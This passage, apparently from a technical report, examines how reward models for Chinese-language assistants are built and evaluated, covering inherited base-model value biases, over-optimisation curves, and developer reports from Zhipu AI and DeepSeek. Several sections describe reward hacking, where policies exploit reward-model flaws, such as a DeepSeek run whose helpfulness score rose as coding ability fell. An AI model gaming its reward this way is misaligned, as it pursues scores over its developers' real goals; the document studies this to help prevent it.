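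The training mixture combined two preference datasets, HelpSteer3 and CARE, with data the researchers curated themselves. Because the same team built CARB, some of the improvement may come from training data that resembles the test's questions and answers. The much smaller gains on the translated test fit this explanation, but they would also fit a real but narrow improvement in cultural knowledge. A test of Chinese customs built by another team could distinguish the two explanations.

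With Think-as-Locals, changing the cultural claim in an answer affected the model's probabilities more than rewording the answer or changing its language. The researchers had found the reverse in weaker models. Larger versions did even better. With a 32-billion-parameter base model, the method reached 84.3% on CARB, up from 71.4%.

### What the base model brings

Two reward models trained on identical preference data can still differ because they start from different language models. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on CheemsBench rose steadily as the size of the starting Qwen2.5 model increased from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Accuracy did not differ significantly between reward models that started from the pretrained version, which had only learned to predict text, and those that started from the version later trained to follow instructions.

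In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models inherit values, and not only accuracy, from their base models. They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each model gave to every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. Some were built on Meta's Llama and the others on Google's Gemma.

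The researchers used word lists from psychology to turn thousands of scores into a measure of values. One list contains words about agency (pursuing individual goals), such as "success" and "skills", and another contains words about communion (forming relationships), such as "love" and "friends". Across 27 positively worded prompts, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the prompts asked for the worst thing ever, as it should if the scores reflect values and not just familiar words.

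The difference was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations. The Llama models' ten highest-scoring words still included more about communion, such as love, than about agency, such as ambition, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. For the Gemma models, the averages were 5 and 0. With a second word list, about morality, the Llama models tended to give higher scores to words about authority and fairness, and the Gemma models to words about care, loyalty and sanctity.

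Ten public reward models differ in many ways besides their base, so Christian and colleagues needed better evidence that the base was responsible. A suggestive case from earlier work involved a Llama and a Gemma reward model that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The Llama model scored variations of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma model favored variations of "Love".

The language models themselves, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, showed the same split in the probabilities they assigned to agency and communion words. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained ones, so it was present before any preference training.

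A further check borrows the idea behind DPO's implicit reward. The researchers treated the difference between the two language models as if it were a reward model, one that would turn Gemma into Llama. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under Llama, q, and its probability under Gemma, p. Very rare tokens spoil this measure. If one model gives a scrap of text a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a million, the ratio is enormous, but neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore weighted the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

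score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p).

The scrap of text now scores almost nothing, while a word that rises from 10% to 40% scores 0.35. On the "greatest thing ever" prompt, "Freedom" was the word Llama favoured most over Gemma, and "Love" was last apart from a formatting symbol. The researchers repeated this for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time. The gap mostly grew with model size, so larger models are unlikely to remove the problem. Two Chinese tokens, 爱 and its traditional form 愛 (both "love"), also appeared near the Gemma end, though with tiny scores because the prompt was in English.

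The most direct evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves from Llama and Gemma. In each comparison, both base models received the same preference data and training settings, while the source and amount of data varied across comparisons. The difference between the two families appeared again and was "surprisingly durable". Preference training can therefore leave some of the base model's biases in place.

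This probably happens because the training loss corrects only what the preference pairs cover. Suppose a user writes 我想辞职开咖啡馆，爸妈坚决反对，怎么办？ ("I want to quit my job and open a café, but my parents are dead against it. What should I do?"). One answer helps with a business plan, and the other explains how to keep the peace at home. If the training data contain few conflicts of this kind, the score may depend on whichever consideration was already more prominent in the base model. Extending the result from single words to full answers is an inference, but it concerns the sort of question on which Chinese readers differ by age and region.

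The main comparison is between Llama and Gemma, two American model families, so it doesn't show which values a reward model would inherit from Qwen or DeepSeek. Llama and Gemma differ from each other even though both are American, so a Chinese base model may not lean towards the values of Chinese readers, and Chinese base models may not all lean the same way. CheemsRM is built on Qwen2.5 and CRM on Llama 3.1, so their disagreements could reflect the base model as well as the labels.

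A researcher could run a proper test with existing materials by training reward models from Qwen, Llama and Gemma on the human-annotated part of CheemsPreference. Each model would then score 自由 ("freedom"), 爱 ("love") and 孝顺 ("devotion to one's parents") as answers to a Chinese prompt asking for the best thing in the world, and the researcher would compare the scores.

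## What happens when a model is optimised against the score

Researchers test a reward model's accuracy on answers collected in advance, but optimisation searches for the answers with the highest scores, which tend to include the ones the reward model overrates most. A reward model can therefore predict readers' choices well on ordinary answers and still be a poor target for optimisation.

### How selection finds the mistakes

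Suppose the quality of a language model's drafts follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and the reward model scores each draft as its quality plus a random error with the same standard deviation. This reward model orders 75% of random pairs correctly, about the same as the leading models of 2024 on CheemsBench. When it picks the best of 32 drafts, the chosen draft's score is on average 2.9 points above the mean, but half of that is error. The draft's quality is therefore only about 1.5 points above average, compared with 2.1 points if a perfect judge had chosen.

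Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove that if quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves, average quality keeps rising with the score. Such errors make selection less effective but not harmful. In the paper's experiments, quality eventually fell, so real reward models must also make more damaging errors.

A rare error in the reward model could have a large effect when it is used to pick the best of many drafts. Suppose one in a hundred drafts of the WeChat message declining dinner is an acrostic poem (藏头诗), and the reward model scores these poems above everything else because poems did well in its training data. Only 2% of random pairs contain a poem, so the error lowers pairwise accuracy by at most two points. But the highest-scoring draft is a poem whenever the drafts include one, which happens 4% of the time with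 4 drafts, 28% with 32 and 78% with 150.

### A curve that rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far a developer can push the score before quality suffers. Measuring this with people would have taken a huge number of judgements, so they instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters from Ouyang and colleagues' work. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised against each proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the resulting answers.

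For best-of-N, the gold score followed this formula:

gold score = d(a − b·d), where d = √KL and KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

KL is the divergence from the starting model, so d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the model would normally write. The coefficient a is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and b determines how quickly that gain falls as d grows. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b.

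In an invented case with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 drafts:

| Drafts (N) | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Thirty-two drafts give 96% of the maximum gain in the gold score, and reaching the maximum takes more than four times as many. The gold score then declines slowly and would return to its starting level only after about 24 million drafts. The proxy's score would rise throughout, so a developer who watched only that score would miss the decline.

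Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for N up to 1,000, then tested it on values up to 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well.

Reinforcement learning gave a different formula, d(a − b·log d). It also moved the policy much further from its starting point for the same gain, so a distance that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at the same proxy score, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

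The gold standard in all these experiments was itself a reward model. The curves therefore measure how much worse a small model's imitation of a larger one gets under optimisation, but they leave out the larger model's own errors in predicting what people prefer. If the gold model and the proxies all overrated long answers, the gold score could keep rising while readers grew more annoyed.

### What later experiments have added

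Over-optimisation also occurs with DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the results but did not stop over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

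Gao and colleagues found that more labels helped, but they couldn't describe the relationship neatly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a law for it. In simplified form, the largest possible gain is about

σ·√(2·min(K, log(p·M))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, K the permitted divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning starts from a known fact about bell curves: the best of n random draws is about √(2·log n) standard deviations above the mean. A policy can choose intelligently only among answers that the comparisons say something about, so limited data cap the gain however hard the developer optimises.

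The researchers tested the part of the law that concerns data. Their gold standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 drafts. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is uncertain for that proxy, but under both curves each further batch of labels helps less than the one before. The pattern held when random noise changed a third of the labels.

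If p is ignored, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. Doubling the million adds another 2.5%. By this law, a developer who already has a dataset the size of COIG-P has little to gain from more labels of the same kind. But the law assumes that the labels are right on average, so it is no evidence that a million machine labels can replace careful human ones. More data from a biased judge would bring the reward model closer to that judge.

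Human ratings have confirmed only the beginning of the curve. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used existing collections of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They gave more weight to items with high proxy scores and calculated how the average human rating changed. For small changes, they prove that

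gain = A·√KL + B·KL.

Since d is the square root of KL, this has the same form as Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N, with B in place of −b. The coefficient A is the product of √2, the correlation between proxy and human ratings, and the standard deviation of the human ratings. A reward model with a correlation of 0.71, like the one in the bell-curve example, would have A = 1 if that standard deviation is one point. The correlation alone doesn't determine B, so two reward models with the same correlation can gain at the same rate at first and then diverge.

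The researchers estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the rest. At the largest divergence they checked, 0.10, including B reduced the prediction error by 8% to 44%. Choosing the better of just two drafts already produces a divergence of about 0.19, so the human evidence covers only divergences smaller than those of ordinary best-of-N, and well short of any peak.

### When the more accurate judge trains the weaker writer

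All else being equal, a more accurate reward model should be a better target for optimisation. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of size or amount of training data, and found weak evidence for this. Newer results for generative reward models show that accuracy does not always predict how well a reward model withstands optimisation.

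Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied English fiction. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used its verdicts to train smaller judges, some of which gave a verdict immediately while others wrote out their reasoning first. Each of these judges trained a policy through repeated rounds of DPO, in which the policy wrote two new stories, the judge picked one and the policy learned from the choice.

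At every size, the judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold judge on existing stories more often than the judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policies trained with the immediate judges reached higher gold ratings. When the judge and the policy had 4 billion parameters each, the best Elo rating was 961 for the policy trained with the immediate judge and 803 for the one trained with the reasoning judge. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of that size means winning about 71% of comparisons.

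The rating of the reasoning judge's policy then fell from 803 to 501 by step 460. A policy trained by the same language model before it was trained as a judge was rated 542 at that step, even though the untrained judge was right on only 60.0% of existing pairs, compared with 83.2% for the trained one. Some partly trained versions of the reasoning judge also produced better policies than the finished version.

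One explanation is that accuracy measures how often a judge errs, but not where. Random errors slow learning, but a judge that consistently overrates, say, stories with a twist ending gives the policy something to exploit. Raychev and colleagues point out that where a judge's disagreements occur matters as well as how many there are, but they didn't measure whether this caused the difference.

Written reasoning may not explain the ranking, because the two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods. The gold judge answered immediately and was trained by the same method as the immediate judges, so they may have shared more of its quirks than the reasoning judges did. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

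Even so, the result complicates the search for a reward model that can judge Chinese writing. The best performer on Ying and colleagues' Chinese writing test, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, also generates reasoning before each judgement. A developer might reasonably choose it to train a model that writes Chinese fiction. Before relying on it, they would need readers to compare the fiction model's stories from before and after training.

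### Scores that are too close together

A policy can learn very little from a reward model even if the model ranks every answer correctly. Razin and colleagues argued in 2025 that, to be a good training signal, a reward model must also give the policy's own answers sufficiently different scores.

As in the derivation of DPO, the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β multiplies the starting probability of an answer with score r by e^(r/β). Suppose β is 0.1 and a policy starts out writing only two replies to the dinner invitation, a friendly message and an office notice, each half the time. Two reward models both score the friendly message higher, so both get this pair right on an accuracy test. If the first model scores it 1 point higher, the best policy almost never writes the notice. If the second scores it only 0.05 higher, the best policy still writes the notice 38% of the time.

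The narrow gap also slows learning. In this two-answer case, the slope that pushes the policy towards the friendly message is p(1 − p) times the gap, where p is the current probability of the friendly message. At the start, the slope is 0.25 for the first reward model and 0.0125 for the second, which is one twentieth as large.

Lowering β would work if all the scores were twenty times too close together, but it doesn't work when the spread differs between subjects. For example, a reward model might separate right and wrong sums by several points, but friendly and stiff messages by only a fraction of a point. With a single β, the policy would improve at arithmetic but keep writing stiff messages. A Chinese reward model that is strong on reasoning and weak on conversation may well have this problem, and the published accuracy scores can't show whether it does.

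Some algorithms adjust for the spread of scores. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy generates several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm usually divides their scores by the standard deviation within that group. Narrow gaps then count as much as wide ones. But if eight answers are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the algorithm still treats the highest-scoring one as a clear success. Best-of-N avoids both problems because it uses only the order of the scores.

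### Whether Chinese accuracy predicts usefulness

If accuracy can mislead, a benchmark is trustworthy only when its scores predict what happens once developers use the reward models. Wen and colleagues tested this for CheemsBench by having 26 public reward models each choose the best of 32 answers, then comparing the quality of the chosen answers with the models' benchmark scores.

They measured quality in three ways. For the first, Qwen2-72B-Instruct wrote 32 answers to each of 87 Chinese prompts that were not in CheemsBench, plus one answer as a fixed baseline. Annotators marked whether each of the 32 was better than the baseline. A reward model's win rate is the share of its choices that beat the baseline. The other two measures were MT-Bench, an English test of two-turn conversations, and its Chinese version. A smaller Qwen2 model wrote the answers for both tests, and GPT-4o judged them.

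On both Chinese and English tasks, the results correlated more strongly with CheemsBench scores than with scores on RewardBench or RMB, another existing benchmark. When GPT-4o's labels replaced the human annotators' labels, CheemsBench predicted the results less well.

The last comparison is the most persuasive because the human labels were better even at predicting tests that GPT-4o judges, where one would expect GPT-4o's own labels to do better. This supports the conclusion from the training experiments that GPT-4o's raw labels contain many plain errors, as well as any differences in taste.

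The human test used only 87 prompts, though, so a win rate has a margin of error of about ten points. Comparisons between reward models are more reliable than that figure suggests, because all the models chose from the same answers. But with only 26 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.9, so small differences between benchmarks would mean little. The annotators may also have followed the same guidelines as those who labelled CheemsBench, which would favour that benchmark on the first measure.

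Zhang and colleagues ran similar checks for CARB, their test of cultural knowledge. In the first, 20 reward models each chose the best of 16 answers. In the second, they used each of 17 reward models to train a copy of the same Llama-based model through GRPO. They then measured the results on three multilingual tests of cultural and regional knowledge.

CARB scores correlated with the results in both experiments. After reinforcement learning, they accounted for more than 60% of the variation between the trained policies in a linear fit (r² above 0.6). Scores on M-RewardBench, Gureja and colleagues' translated test, accounted for less than 10%, a relationship too weak to distinguish from chance with 17 models.

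GPT-4o helped write CARB's questions and also rated the answers in two of the three tests. The researchers scored the third test for accuracy against fixed answers, and CARB also predicted those results. GPT-4o's involvement therefore can't explain the whole relationship between CARB scores and test results.

A simpler explanation is that CARB and the outcome tests measure similar things. A reward model that scores the right answer about tipping in China above the wrong ones should help train a policy to give that answer. M-RewardBench covers general conversation, safety and reasoning, and might have predicted performance on those subjects much better. The outcomes also span many cultures, so the 60% isn't a result for Chinese alone. It makes sense for developers to choose a benchmark that resembles the intended use. A high CARB score is a good reason to use a reward model for questions about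 customs, but not for condolence messages.

Such a benchmark could also test a reward model's hidden representation instead of its pairwise choices. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier to read six qualities, including harmlessness, correctness and verbosity, from that representation. They report that the classifier's accuracy correlates strongly with how well policies perform after reinforcement learning. Their data contain no Chinese test, but the method could show whether a Chinese reward model represents a quality such as politeness to elders.

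None of these studies traces an over-optimisation curve with Chinese raters. Wen and colleagues come closest, but they report results only for N = 32, so readers can't tell whether quality was still rising or had begun to fall. They could fill much of the gap without hiring more annotators, because theirs already marked all 32 answers to each of the 87 prompts, or 2,784 in total. Averaging over smaller random subsets of those answers would give each reward model's win rate for every N from 1 to 32. The resulting curves might stop short of the peak, as they would in the invented case, but they would show which reward models' gains were already slowing.

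### What slows over-optimisation

The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues varied this penalty and found that, at a given distance from that policy, it raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score. It therefore helped no more than stopping the training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

Stopping early can still prevent a large loss of quality. The policy trained against Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge lost 302 Elo points after its peak. The proxy score doesn't show when to stop, so someone has to judge the answers during training. Comparing 200 pairs of answers at each of ten checkpoints would take 2,000 comparisons. If each took as long as one of Wen and colleagues' three-way comparisons, that would be 50 days' work for one annotator, far less than labelling a training set takes.

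Larger reward models also help. Gao and colleagues' larger proxies reached higher gold scores. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments, a policy of 4 billion parameters kept improving as the size of judges that answered immediately increased, even when the judge was larger than the policy. The benefit was less consistent for judges that reasoned first.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of every size did little better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that threshold, more data raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation. Using four times as much data brought a substantial improvement, but going through the same data four times brought none. The Chinese Zhihu dataset is not far above the threshold, which may partly explain its poor results, although the base models in the two studies are very different.

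Another approach is to train several reward models and trust a score only when they agree. Suppose four of them give the acrostic poem 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 and −0.5, and give a plain, friendly message 1.2, 1.4, 1.1 and 1.3. The poem has the higher average, at 1.38 to 1.25. If the developer uses each draft's lowest score instead, the friendly message ranks higher, at 1.1 to −0.5. In experiments, such ensembles have reduced over-optimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were noisy. However, the title of one study that Aouad and colleagues cite states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

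An ensemble catches only the mistakes that its members don't share. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on the same base model can inherit the same biases, and four models trained on GPT-4o's labels would all learn its bias towards longer answers. An ensemble of Chinese reward models should therefore mix base models and sources of labels. As with the distributional models, using the lowest score also penalises answers that judges disagree about, such as the witty reply to the nosy relative.

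Labelling the optimised answers themselves addresses the problem most directly. Aouad and colleagues drew all their training answers from the starting policy, so their law describes the value of more labels on ordinary text. In the invented case, an annotator will find one acrostic poem in 100 random replies to the dinner invitation, but about 78 in 100 winners of best-of-150. A few dozen labels on those winners could teach the reward model to score the poems lower. Selection would then favour whatever else the reward model overrates, so the developer would have to collect new labels and retrain again.

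## What Chinese developers report about their own reward models

In 2024, Zhipu AI described using a learned reward model for every kind of task. DeepSeek did not use one for mathematics and code when it built its R1 model in 2025, and gave as one reason the expense of collecting new labels and retraining the reward model every time a policy exploits it. By 2026, DeepSeek had also stopped using reward models that output a single number to judge writing and conversation, and had its language model judge those answers by written criteria instead. DeepSeek evidently came to trust preference-trained scores less, but a model that applies written criteria still has to rate some answers above others.

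### One reward model for every task

ChatGLM is a free Chinese chatbot from Zhipu AI. In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) report collecting 221,866 human comparisons to train it. Annotators saw a prompt and two answers, considered helpfulness and safety, and chose the better answer overall. An unexpected mixture of Chinese and English counted against an answer's helpfulness. The safety criteria covered harmful content and content that might provoke controversy. An annotator who found one answer more useful and the other safer still had to choose one.

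The annotators tended to prefer longer, well-structured answers. To counter this, the researchers grouped the pairs by the difference in length between the two answers. Within each group, they balanced the pairs in which the longer answer won against those in which it lost.

Wen and colleagues later balanced how often longer and shorter answers win only across the whole dataset, which can hide a bias. Suppose the longer answer wins 600 of 1,000 pairs with a moderate difference in length and 400 of 1,000 pairs with a very large one. Longer and shorter answers then win 1,000 pairs each, but a reward model can still learn that somewhat longer is better and much longer is worse. Balancing within each group of pairs with similar length differences removes both patterns.

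Reinforcement learning raised the average answer of the larger ChatGLM model from 306 to 380 tokens, and DPO raised it to 411. The smaller model's answers became slightly shorter under reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of the improvement in creative writing as judged by GPT-4.

The level of the scores was also arbitrary and varied widely between tasks, so the developers subtracted the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. If the reference answer scores 2 for a couplet and 5 for a WeChat message, a couplet scoring 2.5 gets +0.5 and a message scoring 4.5 gets −0.5, although the message has the higher raw score.

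The researchers also removed prompts for which the reward model gave all the policy's answers similar scores, because the policy had little to learn from them. But scores can be similar because the reward model doesn't distinguish a friendly message from a stiff one. In that case, the filter would remove the prompts on which the reward model most needed correcting.

In a human test with 400 Chinese prompts, annotators preferred the new model's answer on 30% and the earlier model's on 15%, and rated the rest as ties. The new model led by 40% to 8% in creative writing but only 16% to 14% in mathematics, a difference of one prompt in 50. Hou and colleagues conclude that their reward model suited creative writing better than mathematics or logic. However, the scores GPT-4 gave on AlignBench rose more for logic (0.60 points) than for writing (0.47), so the evidence on logic is mixed.

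The reward model behind these gains matched human choices on only 65% of test pairs. That can be enough to improve a model, because random errors weaken optimisation without reversing it. The gains in creative writing are harder to explain, since classifier reward models scored near chance on Ying and colleagues' Chinese writing test. ChatGLM's answers may have become more fluent, more complete or better at following the prompt, all of which a reward model can detect even if it is poor at measuring literary quality.

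Training also damaged abilities that the reward model didn't measure. The chatbot stopped introducing itself as ChatGLM and sometimes produced invalid JSON, a format that other software has to read. The researchers had to add ordinary training on human-written answers to prevent this.

### Suspect labels

Even earlier, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), at Fudan University and ByteDance, released a separate Chinese reward model, along with an English one, so that other developers could avoid some of the cost of labelling. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, they argue that the quality of the reward model limits how good the policy can be. They found the length of the answers and their divergence from the starting model more informative about whether training is stable than the reward model's score, and advise developers not to rely on the score for this purpose.

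In the second Fudan paper, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) examined the preference labels. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders, then subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged the result across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the rejected answer scored higher on average even though the models had trained on the opposite label.

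To check whether those labels were wrong, the researchers had GPT-4 label separate validation pairs. Its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the most negative gaps. Reversing the most suspect training labels produced a better reward model.

The method finds labels that go against the general pattern. Some are mistakes, but others may be sincere minority choices or the result of different instructions. The data were the Anthropic pairs in which Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context, so a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness can treat a correct helpfulness label as an error. GPT-4 had also cleaned the validation set, so the improvement from reversing labels partly measures agreement with GPT-4.

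None of the suspect labels in this experiment came from Chinese annotators. But HH-RLHF-CN, the Chinese translation, uses the original labels, so a similar share of them is probably suspect, not counting any errors introduced by translation.

### Rules first, preferences last

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only rule-based rewards. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, a program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran the model's code on test cases. Another rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for R1-Zero because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would have used more computing power and complicated the process.

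R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and it was of limited use for writing and open questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages and used two reward models near the end, one for helpfulness and one for safety. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs labeled by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order to reduce position bias. DeepSeek averaged the judgments, kept only pairs with a score difference above 1, and made sure the chosen and rejected answers had comparable lengths overall.

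This threshold may have removed many of the comparisons that depend on tone. V3 could rate one answer slightly or significantly better than the other. If DeepSeek counted these ratings as 1 and 2 points, a pair rated "slightly better" all four times would average exactly 1 and be removed. Two competent replies to a dinner invitation might well be such a pair. As with COIG-P, the reward model would then have been trained on clear contrasts but still had to compare answers of similar quality in use.

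V3 had English instructions to write its own answer first, then compare the two candidates for accuracy, helpfulness, relevance and concision, and for creativity "when needed". The instructions do not mention Chinese readers or conventions, though all the training questions were in Chinese or English. The scores that shaped R1's open-ended answers in Chinese therefore came from a model trained to imitate V3's general judgments of reply quality. Wen and colleagues, by contrast, told GPT-4o to judge from a Chinese perspective.

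DeepSeek limited how long R1 could learn from these scores. The last stage of reinforcement learning had 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the final 400 because more steps with them could lead to reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward. DeepSeek gives the example of a training run in which the helpfulness score rose while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, fell.

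That example is evidence of a proxy reward diverging from a developer's goal at commercial scale. The measure that fell was programming ability, so the run shows that optimizing for helpfulness scores can damage reasoning. It does not show whether people liked the resulting conversation more or less.

Over the whole last stage, R1's score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval and from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. Both tests use GPT-4 Turbo to judge open-ended answers, and DeepSeek lists both under English. The three Chinese tests in the same table have fixed answers. R1's scores rose on two of them but fell from 66.9 to 63.7 on the test of short factual questions. DeepSeek therefore shows a large gain in GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of R1's English answers but reports no comparable result for Chinese.

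### A preference written as a rule

One of R1's rewards turned a readers' preference into simple arithmetic. R1-Zero sometimes mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, probably because its base model had learned mainly from those two languages. DeepSeek added a reward equal to

words in the target language / all words in the reasoning.

DeepSeek used a reward equal to the share of words in a response that match the language of the question. If 180 of 200 words are Chinese in response to a Chinese question, the reward is 0.9. In a test on a smaller model, the reasoning stayed in one language with this reward but drifted further into mixed language without it. With the reward, the model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in programming. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people find reasoning in one language easier to read.

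This score required no preference pairs, and the policy can't raise it with answers that flatter a judge. But the rule only roughly captures the preference behind it. A Chinese programmer would naturally write "API" in the middle of a Chinese sentence, and the formula lowers the score slightly for that word. The formula also doesn't measure whether the Chinese is natural or stiff.

### The policy as its own judge

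*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the previous generation's rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For open-ended tasks, DeepSeek replaced the classifier reward model with a generative one guided by rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. It also dropped the large collection of human labels that a classifier reward model usually requires.

The policy both writes answers and evaluates them against the criteria, and reinforcement learning improves the two abilities together. DeepSeek reports that the policy can use its reasoning ability when judging, scores answers robustly and needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but it gives no figures for these claims. Its description of the method also omits the number of annotations, the annotators' backgrounds and any example of a criterion for Chinese writing.

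A reward model that can reason should be better at detecting when a fluent legal answer uses the wrong formula. But if the same network writes and scores the answers, it may give high scores to its own mistakes. For example, it may decline dinner with messages like the office notice and then rate them as suitably polite. A separate reward model could make the same scoring mistake, but using one network makes it more likely. Human annotations could correct the problem if they include enough ordinary Chinese messages.

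These rewards also affect the released model indirectly. DeepSeek first trains separate specialist models for tasks such as mathematics, code and following instructions. The final model then writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists would assign to each token. It can therefore pick up whatever a specialist learned from its judge, including any undesirable behavior.

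| Report | Mathematics and code | Writing and conversation | Source of the open-ended judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | Preference-trained reward model | The same reward model | 221,866 human comparisons |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Known answers and test cases | Preference-trained reward model for helpfulness, separate safety model | 66,000 pairs labelled by DeepSeek-V3 for helpfulness |
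| *DeepSeek-V4* | Rules and test cases | The policy, applying written criteria | Criteria and a small set of human annotations |

### People still judge the finished model

DeepSeek used human annotators to evaluate how well V4 handled professional work in Chinese. The annotators compared V4's answers with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 tasks from 13 industries, without knowing which model had written each answer. DeepSeek explains that automated measures usually miss the nuances of a good answer to an open-ended task. The same objection applies to an automated judge used during training, although cost makes such a judge hard to avoid.

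V4 won or tied 63% of these comparisons, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points for 30 tasks. The annotators' more specific findings may be more useful. They found that V4 was good at long documents and often added helpful points the user hadn't asked for, but sometimes overlooked formatting instructions and was weaker at condensing long texts. A judge that rewarded thoroughness too much would produce this pattern, but other parts of the training could too.

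DeepSeek also tested everyday and creative writing in Chinese, which it calls one of the main uses of its models. V4 beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on everyday writing by 62.7% to 34.1%, and won 77.5% of comparisons on the quality of creative writing. On the hardest prompts, it lost to Claude Opus 4.5 by 45.9% to 52.0%. DeepSeek doesn't say who judged the comparisons when it discusses these results. Even if Chinese readers judged them all, the wins reflect all of V4's training, so they can't show that the new judge works better than the old kind of reward model.

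### Where written criteria come from

Written criteria have an advantage over a bare score because anyone can read them, and a Chinese reader who thinks a criterion is wrong can say so. Written criteria can also correct for hurried annotators. If the criteria for a question about dismissal pay include the right formula, a fluent answer that uses the wrong formula loses points.

But preferences can still enter when a person or model writes the criteria. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a smaller version of DeepSeek-V4 receives a prompt with seven answers ranked from best to worst. It then writes three to five criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 5. The criteria and weights stay fixed throughout training. The policy therefore learns from rules based on the ranking, and those rules don't show who preferred what.

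When raters disagree, the weights can decide which answer wins. In the example of the nosy relative at New Year, the criteria might be keeping the salary private (weight 3), showing respect (5) and being funny (2). The polite deflection meets the first two and gets 8 points, while the witty comeback meets the first and third and gets 5. If respect and humour swap weights, the comeback wins 8 to 5. The criteria look equally reasonable either way, but the swap changes the winner from the answer favoured by the 45% of raters who disliked the joke to the one favoured by the 55% who enjoyed it.

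Other researchers train models to write the criteria. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences to train a Qwen3 model to write criteria for each request, and a larger Qwen3 model then scores research reports against those criteria. Human preferences still affect the policy, but through two language models instead of one reward model.

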